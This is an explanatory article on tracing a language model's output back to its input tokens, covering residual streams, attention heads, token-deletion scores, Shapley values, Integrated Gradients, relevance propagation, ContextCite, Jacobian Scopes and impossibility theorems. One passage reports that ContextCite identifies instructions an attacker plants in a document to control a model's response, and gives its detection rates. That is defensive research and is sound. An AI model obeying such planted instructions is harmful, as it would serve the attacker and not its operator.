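# Tracing a language model's output to its input tokens with mechanistic interpretability

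## How a language model turns input tokens into an output

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Running it repeatedly produces answers, summaries and code. Its operator, who deploys it and has to account for what it does, often wants to know which part of the input produced a particular output. Researchers can score each piece of the input for its influence, or trace the computation inside the model, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

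Suppose an operator uses a model to summarise witness statements. One statement describes a car waiting at a red light and another driving through on green, but the summary says the second car ran a red light. The statement's mention of a red light is the obvious candidate for the source of the error. But the model may also have learned from its training text that accident reports tend to involve red lights, in which case no word in the statement contributed much. Errors in summaries are common enough for this to matter. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, lists policing among the high-stakes settings where people increasingly use AI summaries, and found that most of the video summaries tested left out the central event. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that models still contradict a source even when the relevant passage is in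 their input.

### From text to running vectors

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens. Common words become one token each, rarer words split into parts, and the space before a word is usually part of the token. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Christoph Molnar gives the example of "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Molnar puts GPT-5's vocabulary at about 200,000 tokens. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has a vocabulary of 50,304, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, which the model looks up whenever the token occurs.

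In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) study how models answer questions such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has twelve positions, with "Ann" at the fifth and the question mark at the twelfth. Each position starts with only the embedding of its own token, so both occurrences of "pie" start with the same vector. (Older models also add position information to the embedding; most newer ones introduce it later, during attention.) The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which at first represents only the question mark. To answer "Ann", the model has to move information from position five to position twelve.

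The vector at each position is a running total, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP layer adds. Follow this from bottom to top and the final vector is the original embedding plus everything any layer has added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, build their whole analysis on this property, since a researcher can take a sum apart again term by term. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later one writes its negative, and they saw hints that some components do exactly that.

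Some current models keep more than one running total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four residual streams at each position and mixes them between layers. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off the mixing in parts of this 43-layer model. Switching it off in the upper 21 layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9%, but switching it off in the lower 22 raised it by 41%. The state of such a model is still a sum of contributions, but they are harder to track in the lower half, because what a layer writes to one stream can end up in another.

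### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another, and each layer has several of them running in parallel.

To settle where to look, a head computes a query vector from the current position $i$ and a key vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and a softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern:

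$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training, and $d$ is the length of the query vector. The copying uses two other matrices, for value and output. The head multiplies each vector it looks at by both, weights the results by the attention pattern, and adds the total to the stream at position $i$:

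$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

(Each component also rescales the vector before reading it. Interpretability researchers usually leave that step out of the equations, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do in their survey of the field.)

The two formulas use separate matrices, so where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues noticed an odd side effect of this in very small models with a single attention layer. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it copies from "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in each case.

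The sum in the second formula runs only over the current position and earlier ones. Because "pie" comes after "Ann", no head can write "pie" at Ann's position, so later heads can't find that position by matching on "pie". Earlier studies, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise, found that models instead gather information about a group of items at the position of the last item. Position seven, whose token is "pie", therefore also holds information about Ann. The last position can get a pointer to Ann from there, and a later head uses the pointer to fetch the name.

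Besides the pointer, the model uses a second route, which relies on Ann being in the second clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the routes by replacing the vector at the last position with one from a run on a different prompt and checking which answer the model gave. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, the information for the retrieval built up at the last position in layers 16 to 18. With twenty groups in the prompt, the clause-order route controlled the answer when the item was near the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A fact in the middle of a long list may therefore reach the output by a different route than the same fact at the top.

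### From the last vector to the next token

After the heads comes the MLP layer (in Pythia the two run in parallel). It works on each position separately:

$$m_i = \sigma(x_i W_{\mathrm{in}})\, W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The entries of the middle vector $\sigma(x_i W_{\mathrm{in}})$ are the neurons, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones roughly unchanged. An MLP layer cannot bring in Ann from another position, but it can transform what the heads have delivered. Some researchers think of it as a memory in which a pattern in the stream calls up stored knowledge. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. They are also harder to analyse than heads. With the attention pattern fixed, a head is a matrix multiplication, but an MLP layer can't be reduced to one because $\sigma$ is non-linear. Elhage and colleagues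 left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring rescaling, the logit for a token $y$ is the dot product $w_y \cdot x_T^{L}$, where $w_y$ is a learned vector for that token, $T$ is the last position and $L$ is the last layer. A softmax over all the logits then gives the probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In the pie example, "Ann" should get the highest probability. The highest probability can be well below 1. For the Krusty Krab question, Molnar's model ranked "No" first with a probability of about 36%.

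This whole procedure yields one token. To write more, the model appends the token to its input and runs again. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the formal version: for an input $X$, the model draws the $i$-th output token $y_i$ from

$$p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

so that everything it has already written, the generated prefix, counts as input for what comes next. An answer of six tokens takes six predictions. For the operator with the witness statements, this widens the list of suspects. Once the summary reads "The second car ran a", the word "red" follows easily from those five words alone, and the model may already have gone wrong two words earlier, at "ran".

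### Why a position does not stand for its token

An output can depend heavily on the vector at some position in a middle layer without depending heavily on the token at that position, because the vector can also carry information from earlier tokens. In the pie example, the vector at "pie" carries information about Ann. The initial embedding at a position does not depend on the surrounding tokens, but from the first attention layer on, the vector there can depend on every token up to and including that position.

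It is harder to determine how much the vector at a token's position depends on other tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the median contribution of an input token to the vector at its own position had already fallen to 30.6% after the first layer. For GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) compares the length of the token's embedding with the length of everything added to it since. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the length of the additions is 6.3 at layer 1 and 9.7 at layer 23. These additions include the output of MLP layers, which may add information about the token itself, so the figures overstate how much comes from other tokens.

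Some token positions collect more information than others. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites findings from 2023 that the vector at a full stop holds a summary of the sentence before it, and that models collect information about a person or place at the last token of the name.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which continue repeated text, in models with two attention layers. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head predicts "B". A head in the first layer writes at each position which token came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, in this case "B", and copies the token there. Its attention pattern points to "B", but it attends there because of the "A" just before it.

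A head can put a high weight on a word that is itself irrelevant, because an earlier head has written information from another word there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a production model from Anthropic, on a passage about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", one head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head tends to attend from one place to another that does not belong with it, in this case from Ivory Coast to Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

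*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different vectors at the last position, so the input is not lost. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof and addresses the practical problem of computing the prompt from the vectors. But this recovers the irrelevant words too, so it doesn't show an operator which words mattered. A score for a position deep in the model covers whatever information has gathered there, and tracing it back to the input tokens takes a further calculation. *DePass* (2025) does this by splitting every vector into one part per input token at the start and carrying all the parts separately through each layer.

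### Scores from outside, accounts from inside

The older approach avoids the problem by relating the model's input directly to its output. It gives each input token an attribution score, which is a number for how much that token contributed to the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes two common ways to compute these scores. One is to delete or alter a token and measure how much the output's probability changes. The other uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's embedding. Deleting tokens works even when the operator cannot see the model's weights. Both methods produce one number per token and don't show what the model computed between input and output.

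Mechanistic interpretability aims to give that account. Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". Zhang and colleagues define it as breaking a network's computations down into understandable components and causal mechanisms. The components may be heads and neurons, or features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to represent one concept. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues draw a graph for a single prompt that runs from its tokens through features to the output. Their graphs show what information attention moved between positions, but not why. For the witness statement, a good account would show whether the red light in the summary came from the red light in the document or from somewhere else in the model.

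Researchers disagree about how much of this an operator can use. Molnar thinks that, "except for some initial sparks", mechanistic interpretability "hasn't delivered", least of all for people who use language models, and that the older scoring methods deserve another look. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which is sceptical of the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an April 2025 essay for putting more work into it and was optimistic about having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

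## Scoring input tokens from the outside

Most of the scoring methods that Molnar would like to revisit date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers developed several on image classifiers before applying them to language models. Each method needs a target quantity to explain, such as the logit of one token or the log-probability of a whole answer. Most also need a baseline, which is a reference input to compare with the real one, such as the same prompt with some tokens blanked out.

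A small example brings out how the methods differ. Suppose the witness statement mentions the red light twice, and one mention is enough to make the model write "red" in its summary. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 where the mention is present and 0 where it is blank, and let the target be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The function $f$ is 1 when at least one of the two mentions is present and 0 when both are missing, so removing only one doesn't change it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this function, drawn as a tiny neural network, to show where scores fail when the inputs supply more than the output needs. Real models compute more complicated functions, but documents often repeat information, and an operator who scores their tokens will run into the same problem.

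### Deleting tokens

Researchers call the token-deletion method leave-one-out ablation, ablation being the general term for removing or blanking something to see what changes. If $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$, and $y$ is the original output, the score is

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Scoring an input of $n$ tokens takes $n$ extra runs of the model, which is a lot of compute for a long document. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests approximations that need less compute, including replacing the model under study with a smaller one. The smaller the replacement, the less faithful its scores are to the original model.

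The result also depends on whether the token is deleted, masked or replaced with another. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares attribution methods on six models, warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of removal. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says John lives in Boston, then that Charlie lives in New York, and then where "he" sometimes goes. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

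In the two-mentions example, each mention gets a score of $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0$. That is correct for an operator who wants to know whether deleting one of the lines would fix the summary, since it would not. But the two zeros don't mean that the document had nothing to do with the error, because deleting both lines takes $f$ from 1 to 0. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make feature-by-feature scores fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups instead. Scored as a group, the two mentions get $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$.

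Leave-one-out can also overcount. If the model needs both of two facts, so that the target is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, removing either one takes the target from 1 to 0. Each fact gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, even though removing both facts changes the target by only 1.

Shapley values, from a 1953 paper in game theory, deal with both cases by looking at every combination. Write $v(S)$ for the target when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ tokens. The score of token $i$ is

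$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula gives the average change in the target when token $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the tokens can be added one at a time to an empty input. In the example, whichever mention is added first raises $f$ from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

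The operator learns from this that the two mentions together account for the whole output and matter equally. Deleting one mention changes nothing, so the equal split does not mean that deleting one would halve the chance of the error. Computing the values exactly takes one run for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ tokens. The twelve-token question about Pete and Ann would already take 4,096 runs, and a page of text would take far too many, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

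### Following the gradient

An operator with access to the weights can avoid most of these runs. After one ordinary run, a single backward pass gives the gradient of the target with respect to every token's embedding. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

$$s_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} S$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $S$ is the target. The product is a straight-line estimate of how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The method is old but still in use. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models with each other by their attribution scores, uses it as the default, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

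Where both mentions are present, $f$ is flat, so the gradient and both scores are 0. This zero is weaker evidence than the zero from leave-one-out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, where $x$ rises from 0 to 2. Removing the input would show that it alone takes the output from 0 to 1. But the function levels off at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and an operator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the input had no effect.

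Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only at the real input $x$, it averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the two mentions and a baseline of 0, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each mention is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Integrating it gives each mention a score of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

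That the scores add up to 1 is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies the completeness axiom, the requirement that the scores sum to the change in the target between the baseline and the real input:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's dimensions. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. The operator can check this approximation using completeness. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at the real input, the example yields 0.45 per mention (counting the gradient at the kink as 0), so a tenth of the change is missing and the operator knows to use more points.

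Shapley values are also complete, but the two methods can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues favour Integrated Gradients, their own method, but concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective". They object that Shapley values mix parts of the input with parts of the baseline, and a model may never have seen anything like these mixtures in training. Much the same objection applies to Integrated Gradients on text, because the embedding halfway between a blank and the word "red" belongs to no word.

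### Why the baseline changes the scores

The scores of 0.5 hold only for a baseline with neither mention. Suppose the operator compares the statement with an edited version that keeps the first mention, so the baseline is $(1, 0)$. The target is then 1 for both versions, and with no difference to divide, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 0 to each mention. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. The scores of 0.5 explain why the summary differs from that of a statement with no red light in it, while the scores of 0 reflect that the summary is the same when the statement has only the first mention.

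Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In some cases they recommend computing scores against several baselines. They also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest the zero embedding, and advise checking that the model's output there is close to neutral. This check matters because a language model may not treat a zero vector as the absence of input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, including the average input, random samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence.

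Shapley values involve the same choice, because computing $v(S)$ requires filling in the tokens left out of $S$. One convention uses reference values regardless of the tokens that remain. Another uses tokens that are likely given those that remain. If the text says "Los Angeles" and only "Los" is visible, the second convention will nearly always restore "Angeles", so that word gets little credit. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two conventions agree only if the features are independent, which the words of a text never are.

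Together, such choices can lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that every method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes scores should also publish the baseline and other settings. This seems like the minimum an operator should disclose when justifying a decision to someone else.

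### Relevance propagation and attention weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015, treats the target as a quantity to hand back through the network. It begins with the logit and works down layer by layer. For a layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the usual rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

so each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in, and the small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the division stable. The rules aim to conserve the total: as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in every layer should sum to the logit. Transformers made this awkward. Early versions applied the rules inside the attention blocks and left out the redistribution through the MLP layers.

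AttnLRP, published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, is the version of LRP in use now. It has rules for attention and normalisation, and it can run as a modified form of gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the scores as $R(x) = x \odot \tilde\nabla_x z$, where $z$ is the target and $\tilde\nabla$ is a gradient with altered rules at problematic layers. One backward pass produces all the scores. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), which studies language models that design optimisation algorithms, uses AttnLRP to find which parts of long prompts matter, citing its speed and its sparse, faithful explanations.

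Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the original relevance propagation can produce different scores for two networks with identical outputs on every input, because the scores depend on how the network does the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how the results can also differ from leave-one-out in transformers. The two-mentions network shows another weakness. Its hidden neuron, $\max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 0 when both mentions are present, so the basic rule sends no relevance back through it. The total relevance is preserved, but all of it goes to the constant 1 in the formula, and each mention scores 0.

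Attention weights are a convenient way to score input tokens because the model already computes them and they measure how much a head draws from each position. Many researchers have used them as explanations, but others, including Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019), disputed that they show what a decision depends on. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes raw attention as efficient but "not always faithful".

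An attention head copies the weight times the vector at each position, so the weight alone doesn't determine what it copies. If both mentions of the red light have the same vector, a head that splits its attention evenly between them copies the same information as one that splits it nine to one. The output is the same despite the different attention scores, so $f$ does not determine which split the model has. Deeper in the model, a position may not even represent its own token, as with the "a" that Claude Haiku 3.5 used for Zambia.

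Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked sentences by their attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers. This worked nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Attention can therefore be a useful hint on a particular model, but to find out whether it is, the operator has to delete some of the input and check how the output changes.

### ContextCite: a linear model of the deletions

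ContextCite itself goes back to deleting text, but deletes many pieces at once. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and draws random vectors $v$ of zeros and ones that say which sentences to keep. For each vector it runs the model on the reduced context and records $p(v)$, the probability of the original response. Then it fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

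The weight $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$. The left-hand side stretches probabilities over the whole number line, which suits a linear fit better. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the size of the weights and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with $k \log d$, so it rises slowly as the document gets longer. For a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context, 32 runs were enough.

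With 32 runs, attribution still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same set can be used to score input tokens for every sentence of the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The exception is removing a single sentence, where leave-one-out is the best possible by definition because it measures the effect of removing each one. ContextCite also did better than Kernel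 SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, especially with few runs. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

Scores for single words are harder to get right. In one answer about field goals, the top-scoring word was the "26" in "26-yard field goal", as one would hope. But across a reading-comprehension dataset, word scores predicted the effect of deletions less well than sentence scores did on other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect this is because an answer depends on many words at once, and words depend on each other more than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* adapts the same fit to individual tokens.

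Two of the applications matter directly to operators. When the researchers gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether they supported its answer, the model detected its own wrong answers better than it did with the full context. The method also finds planted instructions, which an attacker hides in a document to control the response. On Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for automatically optimised ones, both below the "more than 95%" reported in the paper's main text.

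Repetition is a weak point here as well. In the two-mentions example, a plain linear fit to all four combinations (without the penalty, and to $f$ directly) gives each mention 0.5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble when many sources contain the same information, and extending the example to ten mentions, any one of which is enough, shows how much:

| Method | Score per mention, two mentions | Score per mention, ten mentions | Sum over ten |
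|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Linear fit to random deletions | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The linear fit loses the signal because random deletion almost never removes all ten mentions. There is about a 97% chance that this doesn't happen in any of the 32 runs. The researchers recommend holding back a few runs to test the fitted model, but the model would probably pass that test here, since the held-back runs would also keep at least one mention.

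ContextCite also scores each generated statement given the text generated before it, so it can miss a source sentence that affected the statement only through that earlier text. If the model learned a fact in training, the source sentence that states it may also get a low score. This is useful for the witness summary. If the operator has ruled out repetition, low scores throughout the witness's statement would suggest that the red light came from what the model learned about accident reports in general.

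### Jacobian Scopes

Work on gradients has continued too. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, published in January, start from the final vector at the last position, $x_T^L$, from which the model computes its logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of this vector with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The influence of the token is

$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert$$

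where $v$ is a direction chosen to match the question. It measures how far a small nudge to the token's embedding could push the final vector along $v$.

The Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the learned vector $w_y$ of a particular output token, so the score measures influence on that token's logit. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". The Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of the final vector. A longer final vector makes the probabilities more sharply peaked, so this score measures influence on the model's confidence.

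The Fisher Scope is for cases with no single right token. It concerns the whole distribution over next tokens, and here an ordinary gradient is useless. The standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, the KL divergence, is at its minimum of zero at the real input, so its slope there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead, which follows from the matrix

$$F = W^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\bigr)W$$

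where $p$ holds the next-token probabilities and $W$ the learned vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. The leading eigenvector of $F$ is the direction in which a small change alters the distribution most, and this becomes $v$. When LLaMA-3.2 3B translated Dante, the Fisher Scope traced "world" to "mondo", its literal counterpart, but spread the influence over several Italian words where the phrase had no word-for-word translation.

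Computing each Scope takes one backward pass. For one example on an ordinary workstation GPU, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, one of passages whose last word depends on distant context and one of German-to-English translation. The best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This comparison favors the Scopes because it selects the best one for each combination after the test, and the margins are often small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on the passages, the average fall was 1.32 for the Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26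 for random tokens. Liu and colleagues did not compare the Scopes with AttnLRP or ContextCite.

Integrated Gradients had uneven results in the same test. With LLaMA-3.2 3B on the passages, it scored 0.69, well below the 1.12 of plain gradient times input, even though it takes about twenty times as much computation. With Gemma-3 4B on translation, it scored highest, at 1.34 against 1.20 for the best Scope. Liu and colleagues think that which method works may depend on the model's architecture. If so, an operator can't assume that the method that scored best on someone else's benchmark will also work best on their own model.

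Like all local derivatives, the Scopes can miss a token's effect when the function is flat around the real input. This happens in the two-mentions example, where the influence of each mention on the target is 0. Influence is also a length, so it is never negative, and a token that made "red" less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely.

### An impossibility theorem

Because complete scores add up, it is tempting to read them as a full account of the model's behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that they can be no better than guesswork for a very common purpose. The theorem has four premises:

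1. The method is complete: its scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline reaches outside the small neighbourhood that the user cares about.
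4. The class of possible models is rich enough to include those that behave in a given way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known implementation of Shapley values, satisfy the premises about the method. Plain gradients, leave-one-out and ContextCite do not, because their scores don't have to sum to any particular total.

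Now suppose a user wants to infer from a feature's score how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Call one possibility the null hypothesis and the other the alternative. Specificity is the rate at which the user correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and sensitivity the rate at which they correctly reject it, each for the least favourable model in the class. Under the four premises, any rule for reading the scores obeys

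$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, does just as well.

The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. In the one-feature case, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, so increasing the feature slightly raises the output. The other model's output climbs from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$, so the same increase lowers it. Both models get a score of 1 because the score depends only on the total change from the baseline, not on the slope at the input.

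For language models, the theorem can apply to Integrated Gradients on embeddings, because embeddings are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete inputs only if these can take more than a few values, and a token that is either present or absent has only two. The same ambiguity still appears in the red-light example, though. If $f$ is replaced with the plain average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients again give each mention 0.5, but deleting one mention now halves the output, whereas with $f$ it changed nothing. The operator cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two models they have.

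The theorem describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. None of the networks was a language model, so separate tests are needed to find out how often the failure occurs in language models.

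*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group. Two mentions of the same red light are very strongly correlated, so there is little point in asking which of them ranks higher.

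Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then testing it on the model. To check whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an image classifier, their brute-force method would need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Operators can often answer their questions with far fewer runs. To learn whether the summary would still mention a red light without a certain paragraph, they can delete the paragraph and run the model again. For tasks where brute force would take too many runs, Bilodeau and colleagues call for methods that optimise the task directly.

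In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) answer that call for components inside the model, such as heads and neurons. The researcher picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does at the behaviour being studied. At each training step, the method draws a random budget $k$, largely preserves the $k$ components it currently ranks highest, blends the others towards their values on a different input, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, because only the order of the scores matters and that order comes from a stated objective. They are right that the method falls outside the theorem's premises, but it could still be inaccurate, and a ranking learned for one loss may mislead someone with a different question. They also prove that after a single training step the expected scores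 equal a centred version of Integrated Gradients, so any advantage the method has must come from later training steps.

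## What it means to say that a token drove the output

Saying that a token drove an output can mean three things. The token is necessary if the output would have been different without it. It is sufficient if the output appears whenever the token is present, whatever else the input contains. It contributed if the model used it in the computation that produced the output.

### Necessary, sufficient or used

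Take the witness statement with its two mentions of the red light, one early in the text and one late, and imagine a model with a backup. One component copies "red" from the early mention. Another copies it from the late mention, but only when the early one is missing. With $x_1$ for the early mention and $x_2$ for the late one, the target is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + (1 - x_1)\,x_2$$

Neither mention is necessary, because the error still occurs when either one is removed. Each is sufficient, because $g$ is 1 whenever at least one of them is present. Only the early mention contributed, because the backup term is 0 when $x_1$ is 1.

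For mentions that are either present or absent, $g$ always equals the function $f$ from the previous section. Editing the statement and rereading the summary therefore can't show which mention the model used. Finding out requires looking inside the model to check whether the backup was active.

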